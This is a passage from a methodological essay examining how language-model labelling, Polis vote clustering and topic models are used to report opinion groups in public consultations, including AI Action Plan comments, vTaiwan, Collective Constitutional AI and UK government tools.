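Such a test might have revealed a group of people who oppose AI altogether. None of the six worldviews fits someone who wants AI development to stop. The model failed to give a valid second worldview to 463 comments, all from Civil Society, which the paper describes as deeply sceptical of AI, with some calling for a halt. Carvão and colleagues discarded other comments opposing AI, including one saying that AI "has no place in the future of America". They explain that they removed such comments because they offered nothing constructive, not because of the view itself,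 and they also discarded an enthusiastic request for data centres in Utah. Still, rejecting AI is a position on AI policy, even when a comment states it in one line.

After a first trial, Carvão and colleagues added rules for comments that seemed to fit more than one worldview. Most of them push the two sides apart:

| Rule | Likely effect on the reported divide |
|---|---|
| If the focus is rights, consent or creative access, prefer Public Interest AI to Responsible AI | Widens it by moving most copyright comments out of a category that many companies share |
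| If the emphasis is fairness for creators or the impact on civilians, choose Public Interest AI over Accelerationist | Widens it by separating creators who also favour growth from companies that do |
| If the concern is who benefits and who is left out, prefer Public Interest AI | Widens it, since individuals and advocacy groups raise this more often |
| Do not treat frustration with bureaucracy as Accelerationist unless the writer is also pro-growth or against regulation | Probably widens it a little by keeping some individuals out of a mainly corporate category |
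| Assign transparency to Open AI Innovator or Responsible AI, depending on its purpose | Unclear, but it hides a demand that both kinds of commenter make |
| If the comment stresses American leadership in international competition, choose National Security Hawk | Widens it by moving many companies into a category that few individuals would fit |
| Do not label such a comment Responsible AI, even if it mentions accountability, unless it is clearly about fairness or ethics | Widens it by removing companies from the shared category |

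Responsible AI is the category that could most easily have included both industry and its critics, since its definition covers fairness, accountability and transparency. But the rules move commenters on both sides into other categories. An illustrator might write, "AI companies should be accountable to the artists whose work they use, and should ask us first." This would be classified as Public Interest AI because it mentions consent. A hospital association might write, "America must stay ahead of China in AI, and hospitals need to know who is accountable when a model makes a mistake." Under the last two rules, this would be National Security Hawk and could not be Responsible AI. Both writers ask for accountability, but the chart would show them in different camps.

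Each rule is defensible on its own. People who want to be paid for their drawings differ from a company that publishes technical documentation, and a single label for both would hide that. But by writing the rules, the analysts chose in advance which difference matters. A rule to prefer Responsible AI whenever a comment mentions accountability would be just as easy to defend, and it would have shown more common ground. Carvão and colleagues do not report how the labels changed when they added the rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

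Another problem with the rule about American leadership is that an organisation might receive two labels just for repeating the terms of the government's request. The government wrote that the plan should "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and prevent burdensome requirements from hampering innovation. The prompt treats technological dominance as a sign of a National Security Hawk, and lists "maintain global dominance" and "cut red tape" as typical of an Accelerationist. Professional lobbyists are probably more likely to repeat those terms than an illustrator who heard about the consultation online.

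Some of the listed phrases also seem to come from particular submissions. "Safety act for AI", listed under National Security Hawks, is the name given in the comments to a proposal from True Ventures, a venture capital firm, to limit companies' legal liability. A reader would probably not guess that supporting limited liability could count as a sign of hawkishness. The team had presumably seen the proposal before it finalised the prompt, much as an analyst might adjust a topic model after looking at its first results.

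Even with these rules, the worldviews do not divide companies into factions. In the paper, Meta is an Accelerationist, an Open AI Innovator and a National Security Hawk. Anthropic is both a Safety Advocate and a National Security Hawk. Google is with the Responsible AI Advocates in one passage and the Accelerationists in another. The hawks disagree about one of the main questions in the debate, since Meta wants the government to support the export of open models while Anthropic wants export restrictions on certain model weights. The hawks all frame AI as a contest between countries, but Carvão and colleagues write that the group is "not a monolith".

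### What the agreement between two models shows

Before choosing a model for the full analysis, Carvão and colleagues compared the labels from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The labels matched about 99 per cent of the time for institution type and about 85 per cent of the time for worldview.

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because 97 per cent of the retained comments belong to Civil Society. Two models that gave out labels at random in the final proportions would already agree about 94.6 per cent of the time. Correcting for this gives

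(0.99 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946) ≈ 0.81,

which is still good agreement. It means that both models can follow the instructions. It does not help to decide whether JPMorgan Chase belongs in the same group as a civil rights organisation.

The 85 per cent is harder to interpret. Each comment has two worldviews, and the paper does not specify whether the models had to match on both, on the primary one, or on either. Six worldviews make 15 possible pairs, and any given pair has no worldview in common with six of them. Two models choosing pairs at random would therefore share at least one worldview 60 per cent of the time (9 in 15), but would choose the same pair only 7 per cent of the time (1 in 15). So 85 per cent could be a modest result if one shared worldview counted as a match, or an excellent one if both had to match.

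The average could also hide poor agreement on organisations, whose worldviews matter most to the paper's argument. Organisations sent about 7.5 per cent of the comments. If the trial had the same mix, the models could have disagreed about every organisation and still reached 85 per cent agreement overall, as long as they agreed on 92 per cent of individuals. This extreme case is unlikely, but separate figures for individuals and organisations would have ruled it out.

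Carvão and colleagues measured this agreement before they refined the prompt. The new rules probably raised it, since they cover many of the doubtful cases for both models. As with the climate profiles, though, agreement within fixed categories would not show that the categories are right.

The paper's finding that industry is divided is better supported. It comes mainly from a close reading of 45 submissions, with quotations and page numbers that anyone can check, and does not depend on there being six worldviews. The claim by Carvão and colleagues that the comments are a "representative snapshot" of American opinion on AI is weaker. People choose whether to respond to a consultation, and a corpus in which almost nine in ten comments concern copyright is very unlikely to mirror the concerns of the whole country. In an opinion piece for a wider audience, Carvao (2025) also calls the comments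 a "revealing portrait" of the tensions in the national debate.

### What individuals worried about

The analyses agree most on individuals' concern about copyright. IFP estimates that around 95 per cent of individual submissions were about copyright, and the IAPP reports that nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals raised it. Carvão and colleagues found the same theme in the 463 comments that lacked a second worldview, many of which describe the use of creative work as theft. These teams used different methods and categories, so the finding does not depend on one prompt or one number of topics. Karakanta and colleagues found that individuals are strongly concerned about AI's impact on life, which is a broader result but compatible with the others.

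A fifth analysis nevertheless gave a different impression. Meyers, who works at Microsoft, processed all the comments with language models to demonstrate the company's tools. In the first stage, described in *Listening at Scale* (Meyers 2025), a model summarised and scored each comment. Meyers started with about 100 comments and spent roughly an hour revising the prompt after looking at the results. Individuals' comments scored low on accuracy and quality of argument, so Meyers added a score for passion to avoid overlooking them. This considerate choice also made the analysis depend on what Meyers had seen in the data.

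The models rated 86 per cent of responses as negative, but it is unclear what those responses were negative about. The prompt asked for each comment's position on the AI Action Plan, which did not exist when comments closed on 15 March. The plan came out on 23 July. A model given the text of the president's order and an angry letter about copyright could reasonably record that the writer opposed the plan, even if the writer opposed only the use of copyrighted work without permission.

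In the second stage of *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight*, Meyers (2025) turned the summaries into a network of more than 123,000 linked ideas, which a program divided into 16,720 clusters. Meyers then asked for the key trends among individual respondents. The answer emphasised privacy and data protection, followed by job losses and suggestions about education, the environment and transparency. Creative rights appeared only at the end, as one of several subjects that attracted emotional comments.

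The difference probably comes from how the tool finds its material. It expanded the question into five narrower ones and collected passages relevant to each. One was explicitly about "privacy and intellectual property", and others were about economic effects, education and the environment. The final answer drew on about 1,200 passages from just over 800 documents, or about 8 per cent of the corpus. A search like this can show that a concern exists but not how many people share it, so a subject with 100 good passages can look as prominent as one with 8,000. Meyers acknowledges this and notes that the findings change with the question. Still, an official who read only the list of trends would get the wrong idea of what most individuals wrote.

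Organisations' comments also showed some agreement, which is easy to miss on a chart of six worldviews. IFP found 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, the IAPP reports frequent calls for investment in data centres and energy, and Carvão and colleagues describe a broad consensus on the subject. All three also found that organisations often turned to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Recommendations to the government named NIST more often than any other office, and both the IAPP and Carvão and colleagues report support for its framework among organisations that otherwise disagree.

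Agreement on copyright alone does not establish that the individuals form a faction. The analyses do not show whether people who object to the use of creative work also agree about export controls, open models or safety tests. Views on copyright also varied somewhat, as the IAPP notes that some commenters favoured a flexible reading of the law to protect innovation.

### Different questions and different answers

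Differences between these analyses can come from errors or from different aims. The red-card teams all tried to estimate the same quantity, so when one reported 0.89 and another 2.93, at least one estimate was far from the true value. The groups that studied the AI Action Plan comments had different aims. IFP wanted to help policymakers find proposals, the IAPP wanted to know which requests the government had granted, and Carvão and colleagues wanted to know where industry and civil society stand. Organisations can raise similar subjects, as IFP found, and still want different things.

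The comparison also cannot show which choice caused which difference, because the Harvard analysis differs from IFP's in corpus, unit, model, prompt and categories. Changing any one of these might have brought the results closer together or moved them further apart. The Harvard data are public, so someone could at least separate the individuals from the organisations in Civil Society and see how much of the divide remains.

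Two of the analyses compare the finished plan with the comments. Karakanta and colleagues found that the plan's topics mostly reflect the private sector's concerns with security, policies and development, and that individuals' concerns are less prominent. The IAPP found that the plan adopted many organisations' requests on education, infrastructure and public-private cooperation, but omitted copyright, privacy legislation and guardrails for high-risk uses. The two results are reasonably consistent. However, shared topics are only weak evidence of influence, because a plan can discuss a subject at length and do the opposite of what commenters wanted. The IAPP partly avoids this problem by comparing specific requests, although it leaves out individuals except on copyright.

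A closer equivalent of the red-card study would give several teams the same 755 organisations and one question with a definite answer, such as whether federal law should override state laws on AI. The resulting groups might differ from the six worldviews. Judging by the Harvard paper's quotations, Meta, Google, True Ventures and the Business Software Alliance would all answer yes, although the paper discusses them under different worldviews and its prompt assigns them to three types of institution.

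## Opinion groups reported from public consultations

A consultation can ask people to vote instead of inferring their positions from their writing. In Polis, a tool maintained by The Computational Democracy Project, participants write short statements, such as "The government should license large AI models", and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements. The program then sorts participants into opinion groups by their votes.

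Using votes solves one problem of topic maps. The two commenters who wrote nearly identical texts about the cost of licences would vote differently on that statement, so Polis could separate them. The votes also cover many questions, as evidence of a faction must. But Polis forms its groups with k-means, which divides people whether or not there is a gap between them.

### How Polis turns votes into groups

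*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program of the same name processes votes. The program arranges them in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If 70 per cent of voters agree with a statement, 20 per cent disagree and 10 per cent pass, everyone who never saw it gets 0.5. Polis leaves out people with fewer than seven votes, a minimum its developers call somewhat arbitrary.

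Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the table to two dimensions. It first subtracts each column's average, which turns every filled gap into zero, so people with few votes land near the centre and look like moderates. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. In a conversation with 98 statements, someone who voted on eight ends up 3.5 times as far from the centre. Small and colleagues admit that this correction is "somewhat ad hoc".

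Polis uses k-means first to form 100 small clusters, mainly to save computing time, and then to combine them into two to five groups. It picks the number of groups that has the highest silhouette score. Polis changes this number only after a different one has scored highest four times in a row, so that it doesn't keep changing while people are voting.

Polis also scores each statement for support across the groups. This score, group-aware consensus, multiplies together the estimated shares of each group that agree:

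consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

A statement scores only 0.18 if 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other support it, even when the first group is much larger.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to several of these steps. Filling gaps with averages attributes views to people who never expressed them, PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data, and k-means can put someone in a group whose centre is far from that person's own position. Grossi's concern is whether the map is fair to participants, but the choice of K matters more to whether factions appear. The silhouette score cannot be calculated for a single group, so Polis always divides participants into at least two. Even opinions spread evenly along a line score highest when split into two groups.

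The developers' main example is a 2015 consultation on Uber by vTaiwan, a Taiwanese forum that brings citizens and government together to discuss new laws. After moderation, the consultation had 1,238 participants and 98 statements, and Polis divided the participants into a group in favour of Uber and a group against it. The first dimension of the map captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and the second 6.2 per cent, so the map leaves out about 72 per cent, though much of that may be noise. The two camps are believable, mostly because the organisers had invited both taxi drivers and Uber drivers, whose interests already conflicted. The 22 per cent is weaker evidence for two camps, since a continuum from strong support to strong opposition would also produce one dominant dimension.

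### The number of groups in 119 conversations

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, collected the exported votes from 119 Polis conversations with 100 or more participants each. Gelauff found the conversations through public mentions online, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of them, so percentages from this sample may not hold for every use of Polis.

The software sets the number of groups at two to five. Gelauff notes that an exported file can still show a count of one, but none of the 114 counts in the study is below two. Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, with the same range and other settings as the software.

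| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated from final votes (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

Three quarters of the conversations had two reported groups. Two real camps would give that result, but so would opinions spread along a single line. The maximum number of groups allowed may also matter, because some of the 12 conversations with five recalculated groups might have had more if the range had been wider.

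The reported and recalculated numbers of groups matched in 70 of 112 conversations. The recalculation gave more groups in 33 and fewer in nine, so the number changed in more than a third of conversations although the votes were the same. A matching number is only weak evidence that the groups have the same members, since two analyses can both find two groups but put different people in them.

The numbers differ because Polis recalculates the groups as votes arrive, each time starting from the previous axes, cluster centres and number of groups. This keeps the map steady for viewers, but makes the final groups depend on the order in which people voted and on when the organisers removed statements. The export contains only the last state, including each participant's group. Gelauff could not recover those groups from the votes "in any meaningful way", and found several bugs in the code while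 trying.

Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are more correct, and they may well be worse for some conversations. But an official who reads that a consultation "revealed two groups" would not expect that result to depend on who voted first.

The history of a conversation affected the number of groups far more than the random seed affected the grouping, so varying the seed would not have revealed the problem. Gelauff varied the random starting point of the first PCA six times in each of 180 conversations, and the groupings were identical in 97.8 per cent of cases.

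### Which statements people see

Participants cannot choose the next statement they vote on. Since January 2018 Polis has drawn it at random with unequal weights, except for a period when a bug made the weights equal. The intended weight is

weight = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]².

Here p and a are the estimated shares of voters who passed and agreed, S is the number of votes so far, and E is the statement's distance from the centre of the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance.

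The formula gives much more weight to statements that people agree with. If ten people have voted on each of two statements equally far from the centre, and all ten agree with one and disagree with the other, the first gets 121 times the weight of the second. After 30 such votes on each, the ratio is 961. Participants therefore soon stop seeing a proposal that everybody rejects, although shared opposition can be as useful to a policymaker as shared support. The formula also gives more weight to statements far from the centre, which separate people most, so an early division on the map may attract further votes that reinforce it.

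These ratios are calculated weights, and Gelauff did not measure how much they changed the results of any conversation. Because of the bug, every statement had the same chance of appearing from March 2025 to July 2026, and Gelauff suggests measuring the effect by comparing conversations from that period with others.

The organiser also writes the first statements, known as seeds. The median conversation began with 23 of them, and seeds made up 17.6 per cent of its final set of statements. In one conversation they made up 77 per cent. Seeds divide people more than participants' own statements do:

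| | Seeds | Participants' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that a majority agreed with | 70% | 84% |
| Votes that were disagreements | 29% | 17% |

PCA captures variation in the votes, so divisive statements have more influence on the axes of the map. An organiser who writes provocative seed statements may therefore influence where the groups divide. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a consultation is supposed to ask about disputed matters. Regrouping the participants without the seed statements would show how much influence those statements had, but Gelauff compared only the votes that seed and other statements received.

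Organisers can reject participants' statements too. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy, nobody saw a new statement until the organiser approved it. Across 112 conversations, organisers rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements. A few large conversations account for many of these rejections, and the rate in a typical conversation was lower.

Gelauff compared rejected statements with others in the same conversation that had received the same number of votes. The rejected ones drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed. They did not draw significantly more disagreement. This suggests that organisers mainly removed unclear or irrelevant statements rather than suppressing one side. But the comparison covers only statements that at least ten other people had voted on before the organiser rejected them, so it doesn't show how people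 would have voted on statements rejected sooner.

Moderation also affects how much of the vote table Polis has to fill in. The median participant voted on 93 per cent of the available statements where organisers let few new ones through, and on 15 per cent in open-ended conversations, although people spent about as long voting in both. In open-ended conversations, most of the typical participant's row therefore consists of other people's average votes.

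### Five groups among 104 voters in Taiwan

In December 2024, vTaiwan gathered input for a proposed Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence by asking what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) reports that 104 people voted online and that Polis identified five opinion groups, an average of at most 21 people per group. Five is the largest number of groups Polis can report, and only three of the 114 reported counts in Gelauff's study were that high.

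Dividing voters into many small groups also affects the consensus score, which multiplies together the estimated share of each group that agrees. To estimate each share, Polis adds one to the number of agreeing votes and two to the total, so that a few votes cannot produce a share of 0 or 1. Suppose all 25 voters agree with a statement. If they are in two groups of 12 and 13, the score is (13/14) × (14/15), or 0.87. If they are in five groups of five, it is (6/7)⁵, or 0.46. Support is unanimous in both cases, so consensus scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

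The organisers used the groups to plan a workshop. ChatGPT summarised each group from the statements that stood out in it, and the organisers built a decision tree from the clusters and the most divisive statements. The 44 people at the workshop then discussed five of those statements, including whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

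Participants voted on each statement before and after the discussion, and these results don't depend on the opinion groups. On disclosure, 53 per cent changed their answer. Average support for having governments prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69, on a scale from −2 to 2. With different opinion groups, other statements might have reached the agenda, but a workshop on a slightly less divisive statement would have done little harm. Telling legislators that Taiwanese opinion on AI falls into five camps would be much harder to defend, particularly since the organisers collected no demographic data on the voters.

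### How groups helped to choose an AI model's principles

Opinion groups had a more direct effect in a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic uses to train a language model. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI.

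The participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes. A full table of votes by 1,002 people on 275 statements would have 275,550 entries. At least 86 per cent of the entries were therefore missing, and Polis's standard method fills such gaps with averages.

Polis reported two groups, and the choice of principles depended directly on them. Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's existing constitution. This put the cut-off at a score of 0.723.

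The boundary between the groups can determine whether a statement becomes a principle. In a hypothetical example, one group contains 70 per cent of the participants and the other 30 per cent, and two statements each have 86 per cent support overall. The first statement has 86 per cent support in both groups and scores 0.74. The second has 92 per cent support in the larger group and 72 per cent in the smaller one, and scores 0.66. Only the first becomes a principle. If Polis had drawn the boundary so that the second statement had the same percentage of support in each group, both would have passed.

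It is unknown how many principles would have changed under another grouping, but most probably would not have, because the participants largely agreed. On the median statement, the gap between agreeing and disagreeing votes was 75 percentage points. But the cut-off of 0.723 is just above the median score of 0.70, so many statements may have scored close to it, and a small shift in the groups could have changed which of them were selected. The votes are public, so anyone could repeat the selection with three, four or five groups.

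Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used judgement in choosing a consensus measure, merging similar statements and rewording statements as instructions, and they call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They discuss alternatives such as a different threshold and giving some principles more weight in training, but not a different set of groups. Moderation also removed some substantive ideas, including the idea that the AI should report illegal activity, which the researchers excluded because a constitution could not give the model that ability.

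They argue that their 21 seed statements probably made no material difference, since only the earliest voters were more likely to see them. That is reasonable for the wording of the final list but less certain for the groups, because seed statements attract much more disagreement than other statements in Gelauff's data.

### Whether shared statements survive regrouping

The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* states that there is "no one 'right way'" to detect opinion groups, and defends k-means as predictable and easy to interpret. Another of the project's pages, *Opinion Group*, treats an opinion group as an abstract concept that need not come from an algorithm. An analyst could instead define groups by people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. The groups are meant to help participants see where they stand and find common ground.

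This is a good defence of Polis as an aid to discussion. It is a weaker defence of the reports, press articles and research papers that, as Gelauff notes, routinely lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public. There is no reason to present that number as a discovery if there is no one right way to find the groups.

The developers also argue, in *"Coherent Mode" for the World's Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022), that tools like Polis can highlight statements with broad support across diverse opinion groups. This claim depends less on the groups being real. If opinions on Uber ran evenly from strong support to strong opposition, a boundary in the middle would be arbitrary, but a statement with large majorities on both sides of that boundary would still have support from people with very different views.

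Whether such a statement would keep its support in other groups depends on how popular it is. If a share s of all voters agree with it, then in any group that contains a share f of those voters, support must be at least

1 − (1 − s)/f.

The worst case is a group that contains every opponent. The table gives this minimum for groups of different sizes.

| Support among all voters | Group with half the voters | Group with a fifth | Group with a tenth |
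|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 92% | 80% | 60% |
| 85% | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The highest score in the Anthropic project was 0.96, which requires at least 96 per cent support in both groups. That statement would have a majority in any group containing at least a tenth of its voters, however an analyst drew the boundaries. A statement with 85 per cent support might not, because its opponents could make up most of a small group. If those opponents differ from their neighbours mainly on a dimension that the two-dimensional map leaves out, Polis would not show them as a group.

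Direct tests are scarce. In Polis data with two groups, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that its own measure of cross-group support closely tracked two others, including Polis's product-based measure. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison varied only the formula, not the groups. It also found no sign that ambiguous statements win more cross-group support, which counts against the suspicion that statements gain such support only because they are vague. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) notes that methods of this kind have had practical success but "lack formal theoretical guarantees".

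Other projects look for common ground without k-means. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, measured each statement's support in the demographic group that supported it least. It also used the method behind Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, which gives each statement a position on a continuous scale and a separate score for support that the position does not explain. The researchers kept statements that passed either test. There would be much stronger evidence of broad support for a statement that passed both and also scored well in Polis than for one that passed a single test. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a survey of such methods, lists the choice between separate clusters and a continuous scale as an open question.

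A statement that keeps broad support however participants are grouped may still lose it when reworded. Small and colleagues report that several subjects with majority support in the Uber consultation became divisive when participants framed them differently. Both groups agreed that fair regulation was important but disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated. Most people in the anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. A minister who read only the shared statements would know that people wanted fair rules but would still have to decide whether Uber needed more regulation.

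### Sorting written responses with Consult

Most consultations still ask for written answers, and governments have begun to sort these with language models. The UK government's Incubator for AI built Consult, which generates themes for each question and assigns responses to them. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's description of the tool, *Consult*, analysts can also see how many respondents agreed or disagreed with a proposal, which keeps the subject of a response separate from its position. The tool does not look for factions among respondents.

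Consult has done fairly well in evaluations. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, the *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) found that it ranked the themes almost exactly as expert reviewers did. Its F1 score for individual responses was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 balances the share of the tool's theme assignments that are right against the share of the right assignments that it finds, so if both shares are 76 per cent, the score is 0.76. Rankings can be more accurate than the assignments behind them because responses wrongly added to a theme offset those wrongly left out when an analyst counts them. These errors cancel out less well for a theme that few people raised.

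*Consult Evaluation* (Incubator for AI, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. When responses were assigned to themes, the Consult tool's assignments matched the reviewers' more closely than the reviewers' matched each other's. By this measure, Consult did at least as well as another human reviewer would have. But this standard is lower the more the reviewers disagree, and assigning responses to themes is a separate task from choosing the themes.

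The Department for Transport developed a similar tool with the Alan Turing Institute, and an evaluation tested it on both tasks. Highways Magazine reports that, without human oversight, the tool found about 75 per cent of the themes people had identified, and that it found 90 per cent in live pilots. If the tool misses one theme in four, an objection from a small group could easily be among those missed, so the evaluation's advice to keep human review seems right.

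The transport tool's theme assignments matched those of experts more than 92 per cent of the time. If there were 20 themes and each response had two, a program that assigned no themes would still be correct on 90 per cent of the possible assignments. But the evaluation also rated the tool's reliability between "substantial" and "almost perfect". Researchers normally use these terms for scores corrected for chance, so the tool's result is probably better than this example might suggest.

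These tools save the most time when staff need a first view of the responses. When the government tested Consult's method on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the Incubator for AI found that it helped staff identify the main themes faster, but that they still had to read every response to write the full report.

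## What published studies check, and what a topic map claims

The UK government tested its consultation tools against human reviewers, but researchers who publish topic models mostly decide for themselves what to check. Bernhard-Harrer (2024), in *Validation in unsupervised Computational Text Analysis Methods*, reviewed 792 studies and found no standard practice for validation. Most of the checks concern topics, so a model can pass several of them without providing evidence of factions.

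### Which checks researchers report

The 2025 journal version of the review covers 789 studies. The reviewers searched four databases for papers about topic models that also contained a word beginning with "valid". They found 1,556 papers and removed, among others, duplicates, extended abstracts and papers in which that word did not refer to the topic model. Two of the reviewers then recorded all 445 methods that the remaining papers presented as validation. They merged similar methods, dropped rare ones and sorted the 32 that were left into eight types. The table separates studies that use topic models to examine a question about society from those that develop the method, though a study can do both.

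| Type of check | All studies | Studies of society | Studies of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing several models | 61% | 37% | 78% |
| Judging the topics from the model's own output | 54% | 77% | 38% |
| Counting errors against known answers, often human labels | 45% | 23% | 60% |
| Using the topics in a further analysis | 41% | 49% | 36% |
| Information measures, such as how well the model predicts words | 24% | 19% | 29% |
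| Comparing the topics with theory, events or other outside information | 22% | 32% | 15% |
| Scoring the topics' top words | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Measures of similarity and distance | 8% | 8% | 10% |

Discourse maps are studies of society, which rely most on the researchers' own judgement of whether the topics look plausible. Only a third of such studies report a comparison with anything outside the texts. Plausibility is a weak test of a map with two camps if the analyst expected two camps. This test has also become more common. Between 2011 and 2022, the share of all studies that judged topics from the model's output rose from under 40 per cent to almost 70 per cent, while the share that counted errors fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

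In this review, comparing several models means trying different models to find the most suitable one. This doesn't test whether the groups are stable, because an analyst who compares five models and publishes the best has not shown that the other four contained the same groups. Using the topics in a further analysis can be circular. For example, if an analyst accepts a map because its "industry" group opposes licences, as expected, the map can't then serve as evidence that industry opposes licences.

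The review cannot show how many studies report no validation, because the search only admitted papers that mention it. The number of papers removed does not provide an estimate either, since the reviewers removed papers for many reasons. The percentages also describe only what researchers reported. Someone may have read hundreds of comments before naming the groups and left this out of the paper, or described a good check as "robustness" without using the word "validation". The sample ends in March 2022, so it provides little evidence about maps that language models helped to make.

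### Four checks on the same press releases

Bernhard, Teuffenbach and Boomgaarden (2023), in *Topic Model Validation Methods and their Impact on Model Selection and Evaluation*, tested whether an analyst's choice of check matters. They used LDA and Top2Vec, which clusters embeddings with HDBSCAN, to model 218,471 press releases from the five parties in the Austrian parliament. After calculating coherence for many settings and inspecting some of the results, they kept two models of each kind.

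Three student assistants then looked for a stray word among nine of each topic's top words. One researcher read ten press releases per topic to see whether they shared a single subject. The team also compared the number of press releases about unemployment with the official unemployment figures.

| Check | LDA, 40 topics | LDA, 50 topics | Top2Vec, 30 topics | Top2Vec, 63 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
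| Stray words found | 24% | 18% | 84% | 75% |
| Topics with one clear subject | 13 of 40 | 15 of 50 | 26 of 30 | 57 of 63 |
| Correlation with unemployment | −0.35 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Both LDA models had coherence scores above 0.96, so an analyst who relied on coherence would have accepted either. Yet the assistants found fewer than a quarter of the stray words, when guessing would have found a tenth. The 40-topic model looked better when judged by reading the documents, because another 16 of its topics combined two related subjects and were still interpretable. For Top2Vec, the 30-topic model did better on the stray-word test, the 63-topic model did slightly better on reading, and the unemployment figures did not show which was better.

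The checks therefore gave conflicting results mainly on whether the LDA models were usable, and less on which of two similar models to choose. Text preparation may explain part of LDA's poor result. Bernhard and colleagues stemmed the words for LDA but not for Top2Vec, and in Gad and colleagues' experiment stemming made stray words harder to find. The two LDA correlations have opposite signs, but each rests on only 16 points in time and neither differs significantly from zero.

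It is also hard to know what a good score would have been for these texts. Hoyle and colleagues addressed this in their own test by first giving annotators six clusters built from known labels, to get a rough upper limit on the score.

None of the four checks would have detected factions, although the corpus contained obvious candidates in the five parties.

### What a reported check leaves open

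A survey of published studies can count their checks more easily than it can judge them. *Modular versus Hierarchical* (2025), a study of mathematical research, would do well in such a count. It fitted BERTopic to 10,000 documents with 72 combinations of settings and had people rate 100 topics, none of which they rated as low quality. The adjusted Rand index averaged 0.34, which the study describes as "reasonably stable". That description is generous, because two maps can disagree about half of their subjects and still score 0.47. Some of the change may come from large topics splitting neatly into smaller ones, but the average doesn't show how much.

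*Dynamics of collective minds in online communities* (2025) went much further than most studies and recruited 1,022 people to test its topics. In one task, participants chose the topic that best described a reader's comment, with three wrong options drawn at random from the other topics. Ying and colleagues found that unrelated wrong options make such a task easy. The study also tested only topics, although the comments came from the readers of five news outlets, ranging from *Mother Jones* on the left to *Gateway Pundit* on the right.

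### Clustering as a source of ideas

Some researchers think it is a mistake to ask which map is correct. In *General Purpose Computer-Assisted Clustering and Conceptualization*, Grimmer and King (2011) point out that even 13 documents can be grouped in 27,644,437 ways. Their 13 documents were biographies of US presidents from Roosevelt to Obama. One grouping separated Reagan and the two Bushes from everyone else. Another divided the presidents by date, with the later group starting at Reagan. Both are accurate, and a historian of the Republican Party would probably prefer the first.

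Their program runs nearly every published clustering method on the same documents and measures how much the resulting groupings differ. It then draws a chart in which each point is a whole grouping and similar groupings lie close together. Points between the existing groupings represent new ones, which the program makes by averaging those nearby. The researcher looks at groupings from different regions of the chart and keeps one that seems insightful. Instability is helpful here because a method that always returned the same groups would give the researcher fewer ideas.

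Grimmer and King tried the method on 200 press releases from Frank Lautenberg, a Democratic senator. Political scientists had long sorted what members of Congress do to win votes into claiming credit, advertising themselves and taking positions. Several of the groupings suggested a fourth activity, which they named "partisan taunting". One press release, for example, called Republicans "Chicken Hawks". Grimmer and King write that asking whether the new set of categories is true "makes no sense", and that it is useful if it helps people notice something.

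To estimate how common taunting is, the researchers used hand-sorted examples rather than the clusters. They wrote a definition and had three assistants sort 500 press releases, chosen at random from 64,033 that senators issued between 2005 and 2007. The assistants agreed about 83 per cent of the time, and the researchers resolved the disagreements by reading the press releases. A separate program, trained on these examples, then estimated that 27 per cent of the press releases were taunts. The researchers also predicted that senators in safe seats would taunt more, and the data supported this.

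The 27 per cent estimate depends on how taunting was defined and how well the coding was done, but not on the clustering of Lautenberg's press releases that suggested the idea. Grimmer and Stewart (2013) similarly accept that it is hard to know in advance whether a clustering method will give useful groups, but consider validation essential when a program sorts texts into predefined categories.

### Topic models as lenses

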